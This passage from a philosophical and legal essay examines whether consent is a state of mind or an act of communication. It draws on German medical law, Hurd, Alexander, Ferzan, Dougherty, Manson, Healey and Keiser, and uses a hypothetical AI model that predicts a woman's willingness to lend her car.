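The defence is hard to reconcile with the rest of the German rules. Under section 630d, consent is effective only if the doctor has first informed the patient properly. *Wirksamkeit der Einwilligung in ärztliche Maßnahmen*, an information sheet for doctors, explains that even competent medical treatment counts as bodily injury and needs the patient's consent to be lawful. So a badly informed patient has not given effective consent, and her operation is a bodily injury that consent does not justify. Yet the doctor may escape liability on the ground that the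 patient would have agreed if properly informed.

On one reading, her hypothetical yes works as a permission and makes the operation lawful. On another, the operation remains unlawful, but she cannot recover for it because proper conduct would have led to the same result. The text allows either reading, but the defence appears in a section on the burden of proof in liability cases, well away from the rules on consent, which favours the second. Even on that reading, the defence goes further than *Lumba*, where the judges still found the government liable and awarded £1.

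The German defence also goes further than *Canterbury*, because it can answer the complaint that the patient never validly agreed to the operation. German law treats the operation itself as the injury. Under *Canterbury*, a patient who would have gone ahead cannot complain that the missing warning caused her injury, but the judges did not suggest that her hypothetical decision would answer a claim for battery.

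Critics start from the patient's right of self-determination. Section 630e requires doctors to give the information orally, in terms the patient can understand, and early enough for her to make a well-considered decision. These rules protect her chance to think the matter over and perhaps reach a decision the doctor did not expect. If a doctor can win by showing what she would have decided, he can deny her that chance without being held liable.

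Better prediction would make this problem worse. Section 630h refers to what the patient would have decided, whereas the test in *Canterbury* refers to a prudent person. A hospital with software that predicted its patients' decisions with 98% accuracy could use the software's records to support the defence in most cases where a doctor had rushed or botched the conversation. The hospital would risk less by informing patients badly as their decisions became easier to predict.

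There is still a reasonable case for the defence. A doctor must explain many things, including the risks, the urgency, the prospects of success and some alternatives. Without the defence, a patient who would certainly have accepted the operation could make her doctor pay for an ordinary complication because he left out something unrelated. But this is an argument against full compensation, and German courts could avoid the unfairness by recognising the wrong and awarding a token sum, as the judges did in *Lumba*. Few patients would sue for a token sum, though, so it might do little to make doctors more careful.

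The wording of section 630h also limits the defence to inadequate information and does not mention a doctor who never sought consent. The German provision is therefore a poor model for defending Ana's neighbour if he never asked for the car. He could at least try a similar argument if he had asked and said he was going to the shops when he meant to take the motorway, by claiming that she would have agreed to the motorway too.

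### Permission and excuse

These rules use a person's hypothetical agreement in fairly different ways, depending on whether anyone could have asked her. If nobody could, German emergency law treats it as part of what permits someone to act. When someone could have asked her properly, it affects causation in *Canterbury* and probably liability under section 630h. *Lumba* uses a different kind of hypothetical decision to limit compensation.

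None of them treats hypothetical agreement as an excuse. Such excuses usually depend on a reasonable mistake about what actually happened. Hurd discusses *O'Brien v. Cunard Steamship Co.*, an 1891 Massachusetts case in which a newly arrived immigrant joined a line for smallpox vaccinations. She held out her arm without realising she was about to get an injection, and the doctor had no reason to think she didn't understand. Many lawyers would say his reasonable belief justified what he did. Hurd thinks he was only excused, meaning that he violated the woman's rights but wasn't to blame, and admits that this is a minority position.

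Ana's assistant could put the neighbour in a similar position. If it tells him "Ana says yes" when it has only predicted her answer, he may reasonably believe that she has agreed, and he has a good excuse for taking the car. If it tells him "Ana would say yes", he knows that she hasn't answered, so he can't claim that he mistakenly thought he had her consent.

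## From 1996: consent as a state of mind

Ana hasn't answered the neighbour, but some philosophers think she could have released him without saying anything. On this *mental-state view*, if she thought "he can have mine today" when she saw the truck tow his car away, he already has her permission. The legal philosophers Heidi Hurd and Larry Alexander set out much of the modern case for this view in two 1996 articles.

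### Intending what someone else does

Hurd (1996) begins *The Moral Magic of Consent* with how odd it is that people can create and remove each other's duties just by deciding to. Consent can turn a trespass into a dinner party, or a battery into a handshake. She traces this power to autonomy, which she understands as the ability to create and remove rights and duties. If being autonomous means being able to change duties by willing the change, she reasons, then consent must be an act of will, which she takes to be a state of mind.

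Hurd thinks that, morally, a person can consent without doing anything that anyone could observe. In this she differs from Austin, who held that such acts happen in public, although she writes that we can remove other people's duties with a nod and discusses consent alongside promising. In a later handbook chapter, *The Normative Force of Consent* (Hurd, 2015), she describes people as making moral laws "by will alone". She also replied to Tom Dougherty, with Alexander and Westen, in *Consent Does Not Require Communication* (2016).

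Hurd takes her account of the relevant state of mind from criminal law. Most serious offences combine a prohibited act with a mental element, the *mens rea*, such as intending the act or knowing certain facts about it. Hurd proposes that a person who consents must intend whatever the other person's *mens rea* would have to concern if there were no consent. If a man must intend to take Ana's car to be guilty of stealing it, then Ana consents by intending that he take it.

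This makes the content of her intention important. In one of Hurd's examples, a woman has sex with a man she mistakes for Robert Redford. She has not consented to sex with this man, but if he reasonably believed that she had, he might not be guilty of rape. Likewise, if Ana mistook the neighbour beside the tow truck for her brother, her thought "he can have mine today" would not release the neighbour.

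Hurd says that forming the right intention is enough only for *prima facie* consent, which other facts can defeat. She compares it to a criminal charge. A prosecutor who proves the prohibited act and the mental element has a prima facie case, but the defendant can still defeat it by showing that he was insane or acted under duress. Similarly, a child may fully intend to let someone do something, but her intention lacks the moral force to release that person from the duty not to do it.

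According to Hurd, the conditions that defeat consent are exactly those that excuse defendants: youth, insanity, involuntary intoxication, extreme provocation and duress. She argues that we should hold people responsible for giving up their rights on the same terms as we hold others responsible for violating them. She expects many readers to find this counterintuitive, and it has awkward results. For example, Ben, who lent out his new car while extremely drunk, seems to have validly consented if he chose to get drunk, unless he was too drunk to intend anything.

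### Waiving an objection

Alexander (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent (II)*, agrees with Hurd that consent is a mental state and closely tied to autonomy. But he denies that consenters intend the other person's act, because he doubts that anyone can intend someone else's act. Ana can intend to leave the keys in the hallway, but the neighbour decides whether to drive off.

Hurd could reply that Ana can at least intend *that* he take the car, much as parents intend that their children go to university. This wouldn't answer Alexander's other objection, that people who consent are often relieved, not frustrated, when nothing happens. If Ana intended the neighbour to take her car, she would have failed at something when he caught the bus instead. But she may have agreed out of politeness and be delighted to find the car still there. Renzo gives a similar example, in which someone offers a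 friend the use of a car to show that she values the friendship, and the offer shows this even if the friend never drives the car. So at least some people consent to things they don't intend to happen.

Alexander instead holds that the consenter intends only to forgo her moral objection to the act. In *The Ontology of Consent* (2014), he calls this waiving one's moral or legal objection, and adds that any outward sign is evidence of consent, not part of it. Unlike Hurd, he thinks we cannot describe this state of mind without moral ideas. Someone with no notion of having a complaint against others could want or intend many things, but could not consent.

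The two also disagree about threats. Hurd thinks a threat can excuse the victim's intention as it might excuse a crime. Alexander replies that consenting isn't a wrong, so it doesn't need an excuse. Criminal courts can compare the threat a defendant faced with the seriousness of what he did, but with consent there is no wrong to compare the threat with. Alexander asks whether it takes a greater threat to turn sex into rape than to turn a gift into extortion. He thinks someone who gives in to an illegal threat has not consented at all.

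In *Consent, Culpability, and the Law of Rape*, the criminal law theorist Kimberly Kessler Ferzan (2016) defines consent as "willed acquiescence", an internal choice to allow something, which people might express to themselves as "this is okay with me". She prefers this more everyday description to Alexander's formula because, in her view, people rarely think about their rights when they make such choices. Ana, for example, thought "he can have mine today" without thinking about waiving a claim.

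Alexander worries that acquiescence is too weak, because people may acquiesce in things they object to but cannot stop. Suppose Ana sees the neighbour driving away in Ana's car from the meeting-room window and thinks "well, there's nothing I can do about it now". She has resigned herself to losing the car but still objects. Ferzan accepts that Alexander has a point, and thinks the details can wait so long as we understand that the choice has to change what people owe each other.

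All three agree that consent is more than a feeling. Ferzan points out that people perform mental acts, such as adding two and two or settling on a flavour of ice cream. So a defender of the mental-state view can accept that consent is something Ana does. Defenders of the mental-state and communicative views disagree about whether she has to do any of it outside her head.

### Abandoned property

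Promising seems to require communication. If Ana silently resolves to drive her neighbour to the airport, she has made a vow to herself, but she doesn't owe him a lift. Ferzan accepts this but thinks that abandonment, the power to give up your property, works differently. In her view, if you choose to give up your bicycle for good, it stops being yours whether or not you tell anybody, and a person who then takes it has not taken someone else's property.

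In Alexander's version, Jane is tired of her lawn mower and leaves it in her driveway, intending never to claim it again. Jim takes it, believing that she still wants it. Alexander says that Jim is guilty of attempted theft but not theft, because the mower no longer belonged to anyone. He and Ferzan conclude that if people can give up ownership in their minds, they should be able to give permission that way too.

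Dougherty (2019), in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment*, replies with a case in which Harriet leaves her scarf at Ian's party and he messages to tell her. She decides to abandon it because it isn't worth the trip, but doesn't reply. Later she changes her mind and messages him to arrange a time to collect it. She seems entitled to claim the scarf as hers. But abandonment is final, so if her private decision had been enough, she would now be asking Ian for a gift. Dougherty also notes that the law, as Ferzan herself reports, requires an act of relinquishment as well as an intention. Ferzan thinks the law requires the act only because intentions are hard to prove, but Dougherty sees no good reason to read the law that way.

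The scarf is a good counterexample to the mental account of abandonment, but a weaker one to the mental account of consent. Harriet can't undo what she has done. If Ana privately decides to lend her car and then privately changes her mind before the neighbour reaches the keys, a defender of the mental-state view can say that she gave permission and withdrew it. She loses nothing by being able to do both silently.

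Even if Ferzan and Alexander are right about bicycles and lawn mowers, the comparison may not extend to bodies. Dougherty suggests that the rules of abandonment depend partly on each society's conventions, which seems much less plausible for sexual consent. Renzo objects that, since Ferzan says promising and abandonment both rest on autonomy, we can't use autonomy alone to decide which of them consent resembles. To choose abandonment as the model, we must already have some reason to think that consent doesn't need communication.

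### Control by the consenter alone

Ferzan's reason is that these duties protect the consenter's own choices. If a woman sees her neighbour crossing her lawn and thinks "that is okay with me", she has made the only decision the duty left to her. Requiring her to tell him would make her power depend on more than her choice, such as whether he can hear her. Renzo develops this point against the view that the other person must understand the message. On that view, someone whose email giving permission landed in a spam filter would have changed nothing, despite doing all she could.

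Kent Hurtig makes a related argument in *Consent and Normativity*, although he denies that consent can make an impermissible act permissible. He distinguishes a change in what people owe each other from their awareness of it. For example, a legislature can give someone a legal right before he hears about it. If a friend writes to ask whether he may stay, and you post a letter on Monday saying yes, which he reads on Wednesday, Hurtig thinks you consented on Monday. This counts against the view that the letter has to arrive, but not against the view that you only have to try to communicate, since you had done that by Monday. His example of a paralysed patient who understands the proposed operation and decides to have it, but cannot speak or signal, is a better test. Hurtig thinks she has consented.

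Ferzan also argues that the mental state is a better guide than words to whether people experience an act as a wrong. She discusses two American cases that Westen had compared. In one, a husband forced his wife to work as a prostitute, and she expressed agreement without inwardly assenting. In the other, a prisoner told the police that another inmate was forcing him into sexual acts, but he turned down protection and asked them to watch the next incident. He outwardly refused but inwardly assented, and the court found that this assent prevented a conviction for rape. Ferzan says that the wife felt wronged and the prisoner didn't.

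The second case is less clear than Ferzan suggests. The prisoner let the act happen to catch a man who, he said, had already forced him, so it would be strange to say that the act was "okay" with him. Experience is also an unreliable test, because Ana would not feel wronged if the neighbour took her car and returned it before she noticed. The argument from control avoids this problem, because Ana has made no decision in that example.

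Private control creates a problem for other people, though. If Ana can silently give permission, she can presumably withdraw it silently too. She might change her mind during her meeting, when the neighbour is already halfway to the shops with her spoken permission. Renzo answers part of this worry by saying that people who deliberately mislead others about their consent lose the claim that consent protects. If Ana has had no chance to tell the neighbour, a defender of the mental-state view could say that he is now wronging her but has a complete excuse, as Hurd said of the doctor who vaccinated the immigrant. This is coherent, but it means careful people will sometimes wrong each other with no way of finding out.

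### The father and the camera

Renzo tests the idea of secret consent with a more dramatic case. A father watching his car through a security camera sees his estranged son about to take some money from it, and has no way to contact him. The father doesn't want his son to become a thief, or to be a victim of theft himself, so he decides to waive his claim to be left in possession of the money. The police catch the son. Renzo thinks the father can honestly tell them that it wasn't stealing, because he had consented.

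According to Renzo, the father prevents a theft, because he acts before the money is gone, though it is natural to say that he has forgiven his son. Renzo contrasts him with the bishop in *Les Misérables*, who tells the police that he gave Jean Valjean the silver that Valjean had in fact stolen. The bishop can only forgive that theft, because he has already suffered it.

One could also object that the son has left his father with no real choice. Renzo replies that the son hasn't threatened his father or tried to control his decision, and may not even know whose car it is. The father is in a difficult position because of his son, but people can validly consent in difficult positions.

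Renzo admits that people will disagree about this case, so he does not rely on our reactions to it. He argues that it is valuable for the father to be able to decide whether his son wrongs him in this way, because otherwise it would be entirely up to the son. This is a reasonable argument for giving the father the power. But the father loses the money whatever he decides, so the argument will mainly persuade people who already think that control over duties matters apart from control over what happens.

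The son has still behaved badly. On Ferzan's account, he is like someone who shoots a corpse, believing it to be a living person. He can be guilty of an attempt, even though he did not commit the wrong he intended. Renzo thinks this account is incomplete. Suppose the son needed the money to prevent a disaster, so nobody could blame him for taking it. He should still explain himself, and perhaps apologise, because his father's decision played no part in what he did. Renzo calls the father's consent *defective* because it removes the father's claim but leaves the son with moral reasons to make amends.

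### Deciding and being disposed to agree

Now suppose the father has fallen asleep in front of the screen. He would have waived his claim if he had been awake, and anyone who knows him could have predicted that. But he hasn't waived it, so the son steals the money. The mental-state view requires less than views that also require communication, but it still requires something to have happened in the father's mind.

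The same is true of Ana. Suppose that on 95 of 100 afternoons she would lend the neighbour her car if he asked, but on only 4 has she thought about it and decided to let him. An assistant that predicts every afternoon that she would agree is right 95 times, but if the neighbour treats each prediction as a sign that she has already released him, he is right 4 times.

The assistant could try to detect her decision instead. Suppose Ana wrote in her diary, "His car's been towed, he can use mine". That is strong evidence that she has decided, so on the mental-state view the assistant could tell the neighbour that he has permission. A device that read her decisions directly, which Renzo also imagines, would detect them more reliably. But the permission would still come from Ana's decision. If she wrote the entry as a reminder to think about it later, the neighbour doesn't have permission, however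 reasonable the assistant's inference was.

Evidence of what Ana wants is not enough either. As Renzo points out, someone may want another person to kiss her and still decide not to allow it. An assistant that knew all of Ana's desires would still have to find out what she had decided to permit.

American tort law is less strict about this distinction. Ferzan cites an illustration from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law. A patient agrees to a nose operation. He also wants his tonsils out but forgets to say so, and the surgeon removes them while he is unconscious. The *Restatement* counts his actual willingness as consent. Ferzan uses this to support her view, but notes that neither the *Restatement* nor a later survey identified any real cases of consent that nobody had expressed. The illustration doesn't quite fit her definition, though, because the patient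 wanted his tonsils out but it isn't clear that he ever chose to let the surgeon remove them.

If willingness is enough for consent, even without a choice, then a good prediction of someone's attitudes comes closer to showing that she has consented. The prediction must still be about an attitude she has now. The patient already wanted the second operation before he was anaesthetised, but on most afternoons Ana has no attitude towards lending her car to the neighbour.

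She might, however, have a standing decision. People don't think "that is okay with me" every time somebody crosses their lawn. Ana may have decided years ago that her neighbours could always use the path beside her house, and on the mental-state view that decision can still release them from their duty to keep off it while she is asleep or in a meeting. If she had once made a similar decision about her car, the neighbour could take it this afternoon without her thinking about it. If she merely tends to say yes when people ask, she would probably decide to lend him the car, but until she does, he still has a duty to leave it alone.

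## From 2011: consent as communication

Hurd, Alexander and Ferzan would count a standing decision about the car as consent, even if Ana had never mentioned it to anyone. Philosophers who hold a *communicative view* think she also has to communicate her decision, though they disagree about whether an attempt is enough.

### Choosing and consenting

In *The Possibility of Consent* (2011) and *Shaping the Normative Landscape* (2012), David Owens asks why people want the power to consent. One obvious answer is that it gives them control over what happens to their bodies and belongings. Owens thinks they also have an interest in controlling whether an act wrongs them, separate from their interest in whether it happens.

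Dental treatment shows the difference between consenting to something and choosing it. Suppose Ana tells her dentist that he may pull her sore tooth if he can't save it. She has consented to an extraction but hasn't chosen one, because he will decide after examining the tooth. Now suppose she wants the tooth out but doesn't want to pay. She knows that this dentist often pulls teeth without asking, so she tells him that she has come only for a check-up, expecting him to ignore her and planning to refuse the bill. If he pulls the tooth, she gets the result she chose, but she never released him from his duty to leave it alone. Alexander could agree that she didn't consent, since she intends to keep her complaint against him.

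Owens holds that people's choices matter because they have an interest in controlling events. He thinks consent depends on a different interest, which is that certain acts should count as wronging them unless they declare otherwise. If Ana put an unbreakable lock on her car, she would control who drove it, but she would also want to be able to make it all right for a friend to drive it.

This explains why a forecast of Ana's choices is not a use of her power, but it doesn't yet explain why she has to tell anybody. The father who silently let his son take the money also wanted to control whether his son wronged him, and Renzo thinks the father did so without declaring anything.

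### Promises and permissions

Tom Dougherty argued in *Yes Means Yes* (2015) that consent requires communication. He thought the debate had stalled because philosophers kept trading examples of people who privately intend to consent. He later recalled that philosophers had reported opposite intuitions about these examples, sometimes about the same case. So he turned to promising, because people agree more about what a promise requires.

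A promise gives the speaker a duty, while consent removes a duty from the other person, and people often do both at once. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Why Communication is Needed for Consent* (2016) quotes Dougherty's example of Paula, who lets Tim use her car while she is away in return for his watering her plants. It would be odd if Tim had to say something to make his promise but Paula could consent without saying anything. Or Paula might write to Tim that he can stay in her house and that she will stock the fridge. It would be odd if he had permission to stay before she wrote, but she had made no promise about the fridge until she did.

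Releasing someone from a promise is an even closer comparison, because it removes a duty, as consent does. Suppose Tim has promised Paula to water the plants every day, and Paula decides on the beach that twice a week is plenty, without telling Tim. He then waters them only twice that week. If this breaks his promise, her private decision was not enough to remove a duty he owed her. But a defender of the mental-state view can reply that Tim has met his duty without knowing it. People seem likely to disagree about this case for the same reasons they disagree about consent.

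Dougherty therefore needed to explain why promises require communication, and to show that the explanation extends to consent. Put together from Philosophical Disquisitions and from Smith (2024), in *Does morally valid consent require communication?*, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Promises let people rely on each other, give the recipient some control over what the other person does, and build trust. They can do this only if both people know about the duty, and each knows that the other knows.
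2. Consent is useful in similar ways. It makes intimacy possible, allows a surgeon to operate, and lets people share their belongings.
3. For consent to do this, people must be able to hold each other to account. If someone acts without Ana's consent, she can confront him and expect him to make up for it.
4. They can do so only if they have a common belief about whether she consented. Each must hold the belief and think that the other holds it.
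5. Creating this common belief takes public behaviour, which will typically be communication.

Dougherty concluded that valid consent always requires public behaviour, and that the behaviour has to be communication when the stakes are high.

The last step is weaker than it looks because, as Philosophical Disquisitions points out, people can also come to share a belief through custom. If you have always fed your neighbour's cat when she is away, you may both come to think you have a duty to do it, although neither of you has ever said so. Communication is more reliable than custom, which is a reason to prefer it, but Dougherty needs to show that it is necessary. The general purpose of consent also doesn't determine what a particular act of consent requires, just as a letter is meant to be read but is still a letter if nobody opens it.

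An assistant could create some common knowledge by itself. Suppose it sends Ana and the neighbour the same message: "Ana would be happy to lend the car this afternoon." Each can see that the other has read it, so they both know about the forecast, and each knows that the other knows. But if Ana doesn't reply, even with a thumbs-up, she hasn't released the neighbour from his duty not to take the car, so neither of them can know that she has. Dougherty thinks that failing to protest is too ambiguous to count as consent, at least to sex.

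Dougherty gave a more exact account in his book *The Scope of Consent* (2021). As Räty quotes him in *The Value of Uptake* (2024), people consent either by giving a directive or by expressing permission. "Go on, take the car" is a directive. To express permission, Ana must deliberately behave in a way that indicates she is releasing the neighbour from a duty. Räty notes that nobody has to observe this behaviour for it to count.

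### A lesser wrong

In their 2016 reply, Alexander and colleagues accepted Dougherty's view of promises but rejected it for consent. The coauthors differ slightly over which attitude counts as consent, but agree that this attitude changes the morality of another person's conduct even if no one communicates it.

There is a reason to draw the line here. A promise gives the hearer a new claim, which he can hardly rely on if he has never heard of it. A person who consents gives up a protection of her own, so it is less obvious that anyone else has to be involved.

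They also argued that Dougherty's view would make the criminal law unjust. In their example, Sue wants Sam to have sex with her but worries about what he will think of her, so she resists. He carries on, and she is pleased. They said that Sam may be culpable, and that a court might even punish him for an attempt, but that he did not wrong her. They claimed that Dougherty must treat Sam as no less culpable than a man who knows that a woman is unwilling.

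Dougherty replied in 2019 with a less troubling version of the case. Sid and Sara are shy and inexperienced. Each privately decides to have sex if the other is willing, and they go ahead without either giving any sign of being willing. Sid assumes that Sara would refuse if she were unwilling. Dougherty still thinks that Sid acts impermissibly. But although an act is either permissible or not, impermissible acts vary in how bad they are. Stealing a pear and committing murder are both impermissible, and murder is far worse. Similarly, sex without communicated consent is much worse when it is also against the person's will.

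On this approach, the law could leave Sid unpunished or create a lesser offence for what he did. The American Law Institute, which drafts model criminal laws for US states, considered a similar approach in a draft that included a misdemeanour for sex without communicated agreement, alongside more serious offences defined in other terms. In 2016 the Institute decided against it and defined consent as willingness.

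Dougherty's reply has a drawback, which he accepts. If the worst offences are those against a person's will, then her state of mind determines whether the most serious wrong has occurred, and communication determines only whether a wrong remains once she is willing. He adds that two popular slogans, that consent is affirmative consent and that sex without consent is rape, cannot both be true if "consent" means the same thing in each and rape means sex against the victim's will.

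Suppose the neighbour takes Ana's car after the assistant correctly predicts that she is willing. If Dougherty is right, the prediction could be good evidence that the neighbour has committed only a fairly minor wrong, but not that he had permission.

### Trying to change someone's reasons

Neil Manson argues in *Permissive consent* that consent cannot be completed in the mind because of the kind of intention it involves. He starts with Enoch's distinction between two ways of giving someone a reason. If you tell a friend holding an umbrella that the rain has stopped, you give her a reason to put it down, but only because she already had a reason to do so once it was dry. A colonel who orders an attack intends to give his soldiers a reason to attack, intends them to recognise this intention, and intends the reason to depend on their recognising it.

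The words he uses hardly matter. He could give the order by waving his hand, or by saying "The sun is out in Florida" if that is the agreed code. But if he accidentally sends a draft that reads "attack now", he hasn't given an order.

Manson thinks that consent has the same structure as an order, even though orders impose duties and consent removes them. A defender of the mental-state view might say that this difference means only orders need an audience. Manson answers that orders can remove duties too. When a colonel calls off an attack, he removes the soldiers' duty to carry it out, and he has to issue this order just as he issued the first one. Similarly, Ana intends to release the neighbour from a duty by getting him to recognise that she intends to. She can't do this through an act that gives him nothing to recognise, just as she can't place a bet by picking a horse in her head.

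Two of Manson's examples concern people who say one thing and think another. In the first, a woman tells her boss that he can take her vintage motorcycle for a ride, because she wants to please him and thinks it doesn't work. The motorcycle does work, and he rides it. Manson thinks she has consented, although she never inwardly gave up her objection. In the second, a woman has decided to let a suitor kiss her hand, but a richer suitor is watching, so she says no. The first suitor kisses it anyway. Manson thinks he wrongs her, even though she had privately decided to let him.

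If Manson is right, an assistant that could detect what people think but don't say would be less useful than it sounds. Ana's yes would release the neighbour from his duty to leave the car alone, even if the assistant could tell she was only being polite. He would still have that duty if she said no, even if the assistant could tell she was secretly willing.

Manson's argument depends on consent working like an order, which supporters of the mental-state view need not accept. He argues for this with the example of a surgeon who receives a patient's signed consent form, thanks her, and says he will take it into account when deciding whether it is permissible to operate. The surgeon has clearly failed to understand that the decision is the patient's. But Alexander could agree, and add that she made the decision before she signed. The example is more damaging to the view that consent is only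 evidence.

Manson also concedes that a change in someone's state of mind can change what wrongs her, even if she hasn't used a normative power. If she silently loses her faith, a remark that would have wronged her last year by deeply offending her religious convictions may no longer wrong her. A defender of the assistant might say that Ana's willingness works like this, so that borrowing her car stops being a wrong. He would then need to show that a duty to leave someone's property alone depends on her attitudes in the way that a duty not to offend her might.

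Victor Tadros, in *Wrongs and Crimes* (2016), puts more weight on the purpose of consent. In his view, a person who consents is trying to change how someone else reasons about what to do. If Ana makes up her mind and keeps it to herself, she hasn't tried to influence the neighbour's reasoning. Tadros's view also seems to rule out the father's silent consent, because the father has no way of reaching his son. The assistant's message that "Ana would say yes" affects the neighbour's reasoning, but Ana isn't the one trying to affect it.

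### The value of being asked

Healey (2022), in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, argues that control is only part of what people want from consent. He imagines a wife, Mary, who can stop her husband Ted from having sex with her against her will by raising a protective barrier between them. She has complete control over what happens. Healey then supposes she also controls whether Ted wrongs her, the kind of control Owens describes. Something is still badly wrong with the marriage, because Ted takes no notice of whether he has her permission.

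Healey concludes that people want others to be guided by their consent, and want both sides to know it. If Carla wants to borrow a book that Dan's mother gave him, it matters to their friendship that she asks, even if Dan has an excellent lock on his door. Their shared understanding that she wouldn't take the book without his permission is part of what makes the friendship good.

A car could have something like Mary's barrier. Suppose Ana's assistant controls the locks and opens the doors for the neighbour only when it predicts, always correctly, that she would agree. The neighbour tries the handle every morning. He never gets the car on a day when she would have refused, but he checks only the lock and ignores Ana. If she saw him doing this, she could reasonably object.

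Healey uses this value to support a *publicity condition*. Ana's act counts as consent only if she and the neighbour can both observe it, and both know that they can. He compares consent to a traffic light that two people can see, and can see each other seeing. Renée Bolinger had already argued that consent should be observable because of the risk of mistake. Healey's condition goes further because it also covers what each person knows about the other.

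One could object, as Ferzan does in a similar case, that Ted's disrespect is a separate problem from whether his wife consents. Healey replies that Ted can stop being disrespectful only by letting her consent guide him, so an interest in avoiding such disrespect should help shape the rules about consent. This is a good argument for a general practice of asking, but it less clearly shows that a private decision is ineffective, since Ana could release the neighbour silently and still complain that he should have asked.

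Healey's main examples are friends and sexual partners, and he thinks that shared understanding may matter less in business between strangers. He also leaves open whether people could make consent public without communicating it, perhaps with futuristic brain scanners. If a screen in the hallway displayed Ana's decisions, and she and the neighbour both knew it, she might satisfy the publicity condition without sending him a message. If the screen displayed forecasts instead, he would learn only what she was likely to decide.

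### The unread email

Suppose Ana emails the neighbour at noon, "Take the car this afternoon if you need it." The email goes to a spam folder, as in Renzo's example, and the neighbour takes the car at one o'clock without having seen the message. Has Ana released him from his duty not to take it?

On the mental-state view, she consented before she typed anything. Manson thinks an attempt is enough. In his version, a woman leaves a note saying that a man may ride her motorcycle, and he rides it without seeing the note. He is blameworthy but doesn't wrong her. Dougherty's later account seems to give the same answer, because writing the email was a deliberate act that indicated permission.

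Other philosophers require *uptake*, which usually means that the other person realises he is being given consent. Bromwich and Millum (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, argue that the two people must reach, through successful communication, a shared understanding of how the boundaries between them will change. On this view, the neighbour takes the car without permission. Healey's condition falls somewhere in between. Ana and the neighbour must both know that he can see the email, though he need not have opened it. It is doubtful that they both know this if the email is in his spam folder.

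The email is also a problem for Dougherty's 2015 argument, because it produces no common belief about whether Ana has consented. If holding people to account requires such a belief, the argument supports requiring uptake, which his later account does not do. If it is enough that the email might have produced one, we need to know why a diary left open on the kitchen table wouldn't also be enough.

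Alexander and colleagues offer a similar case as a counterexample to Dougherty in their 2016 reply. Jane asks Ken to invite Jim to her party, but Ken tells Jim that he isn't welcome, and Jim turns up anyway. Dougherty points out that Jane expressed her decision publicly by telling Ken. The case is a problem only for philosophers who think that consent has to reach the person it is meant for.

Requiring uptake has a stranger result when someone withdraws consent. If Ana could withdraw her permission only by reaching the neighbour, he could keep the car all weekend by leaving his phone at home. A defender could require uptake only for giving consent. That would protect Ana, but the neighbour could then wrong her without any way of knowing it, which is the problem that private withdrawal caused for the mental-state view.

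Räty thinks that the other person sometimes has to accept the permission as well as understand the message. For example, Robbie has been dating Fernanda for a few months, and he offers her a key to his flat and tells her to come and go as she pleases. This would take their relationship a step further, and Räty argues that he can't do that on his own. Her argument covers only consent that changes a relationship, so it probably doesn't apply to lending someone a car for an afternoon. Where it does apply, even a perfect forecast of Robbie's offer would leave out Fernanda's acceptance.

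An assistant could help the neighbour by finding Ana's email and telling him about it, which would provide the uptake that some of these philosophers require. It would be delivering a message she had actually written.

### More than one kind of consent

Keiser (2022), in *The Case for Consent Pluralism*, argues that both sides are partly right, because states of mind and behaviour can each release someone from a duty, but in different ways. Acting against someone's preferences can wrong her, and her state of mind can remove that wrong. Running an unjustified risk of acting against her preferences can also wrong her, and her behaviour can remove that second wrong by showing what she wants.

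This gives Keiser an answer to the claim that Sam was culpable but did not wrong Sue. If someone points a partly loaded gun at another person's head and pulls the trigger without knowing whether it will fire, he wrongs her even if it doesn't. Similarly, Sam wronged Sue if he took an unjustified risk of having sex with her against her will, even though she turned out to be willing.

Keiser also rejects the *hybrid view*, on which consent always requires both the right state of mind and the right behaviour. In one example, Mona and Lisa are long-term partners. Lisa sleeps through her alarm one morning, and Mona wakes her with a kiss, which Lisa doesn't mind. Keiser thinks Mona does nothing wrong, although Lisa has given no sign of agreement that day, because Mona knows her well enough that there is little risk she will mind.

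Of the views that give communication a role of its own, this one allows the most use of prediction. Ana's assistant might know her about as well as Mona knows Lisa. It was wrong in 2 of the 92 cases where it predicted she would say yes, so relying on such a prediction carries a risk of about 1 in 46 of going against what she would have said. That risk might be acceptable for lending a car for an afternoon, though not for surgery.

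But a low risk deals with only one of Keiser's two wrongs, because Ana must also have the right state of mind. For illustration, Keiser treats a person as mentally consenting to an act whenever she is not opposed to it. On that definition, Ana might already consent to the loan without having thought about it, and the assistant's forecast would be good evidence that she does. Keiser doesn't defend this definition, and it seems too weak. It would count Ana as consenting to many things that have never crossed her mind, and it is hard to see how she exercises any power over her car by failing to think about lending it.

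Another difficulty with treating risk reduction as a kind of consent is that the neighbour could reduce his risk without any act of Ana's, by asking her sister what she thinks or looking up how often Ana lends things. Keiser says that consent has to express the agency of the person who gives it, and a forecast doesn't do that, even if it lowers the risk as much as Ana's own words would. The assistant can make the neighbour less reckless, which is worth something, but he would still need Ana's permission.

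### Certain knowledge

To set aside doubts about accuracy, suppose the assistant can't be wrong. It tells the neighbour that Ana has privately decided to let him have the car, and he knows for certain that this is true. He has permission on the mental-state view but not on the communicative view, because Ana has neither expressed her decision nor tried to. Similarly, if he knew for certain that a friend meant to promise him a lift tomorrow, she would not yet have promised and could still change her mind without breaking her word.

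Even if he is certain that she would agree if he asked, he doesn't have permission on either view, because she has not decided or communicated anything.

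## 2017: where hypothetical consent counts

A defender of Ana's assistant could grant that she hasn't consented on either view and still think it matters that she would consent. People often justify borrowing a pen by saying its owner wouldn't mind, and doctors justify treating an unconscious patient by saying she would surely agree. Hypothetical consent might make some acts permissible for a reason of its own, even if it isn't a kind of consent.

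### Justifying rules and voiding refusals

In *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, Stark (2000) argues that hypothetical consent can justify principles, though she accepts Dworkin's point that it cannot bind anyone. If a stranger weeds your garden and then demands $25, he has no right to the money, even if you would have agreed to that price beforehand. But on her account, if suitably idealised people would choose a principle for their society, every actual person has a reason to accept it, and this makes the principle legitimate. Showing that citizens must obey it, or that the state may force them to, requires a separate argument. So if idealised neighbours would choose a car-sharing rule, that could show it is a good rule for Ana's street, but not that anyone may take her car before she joins.

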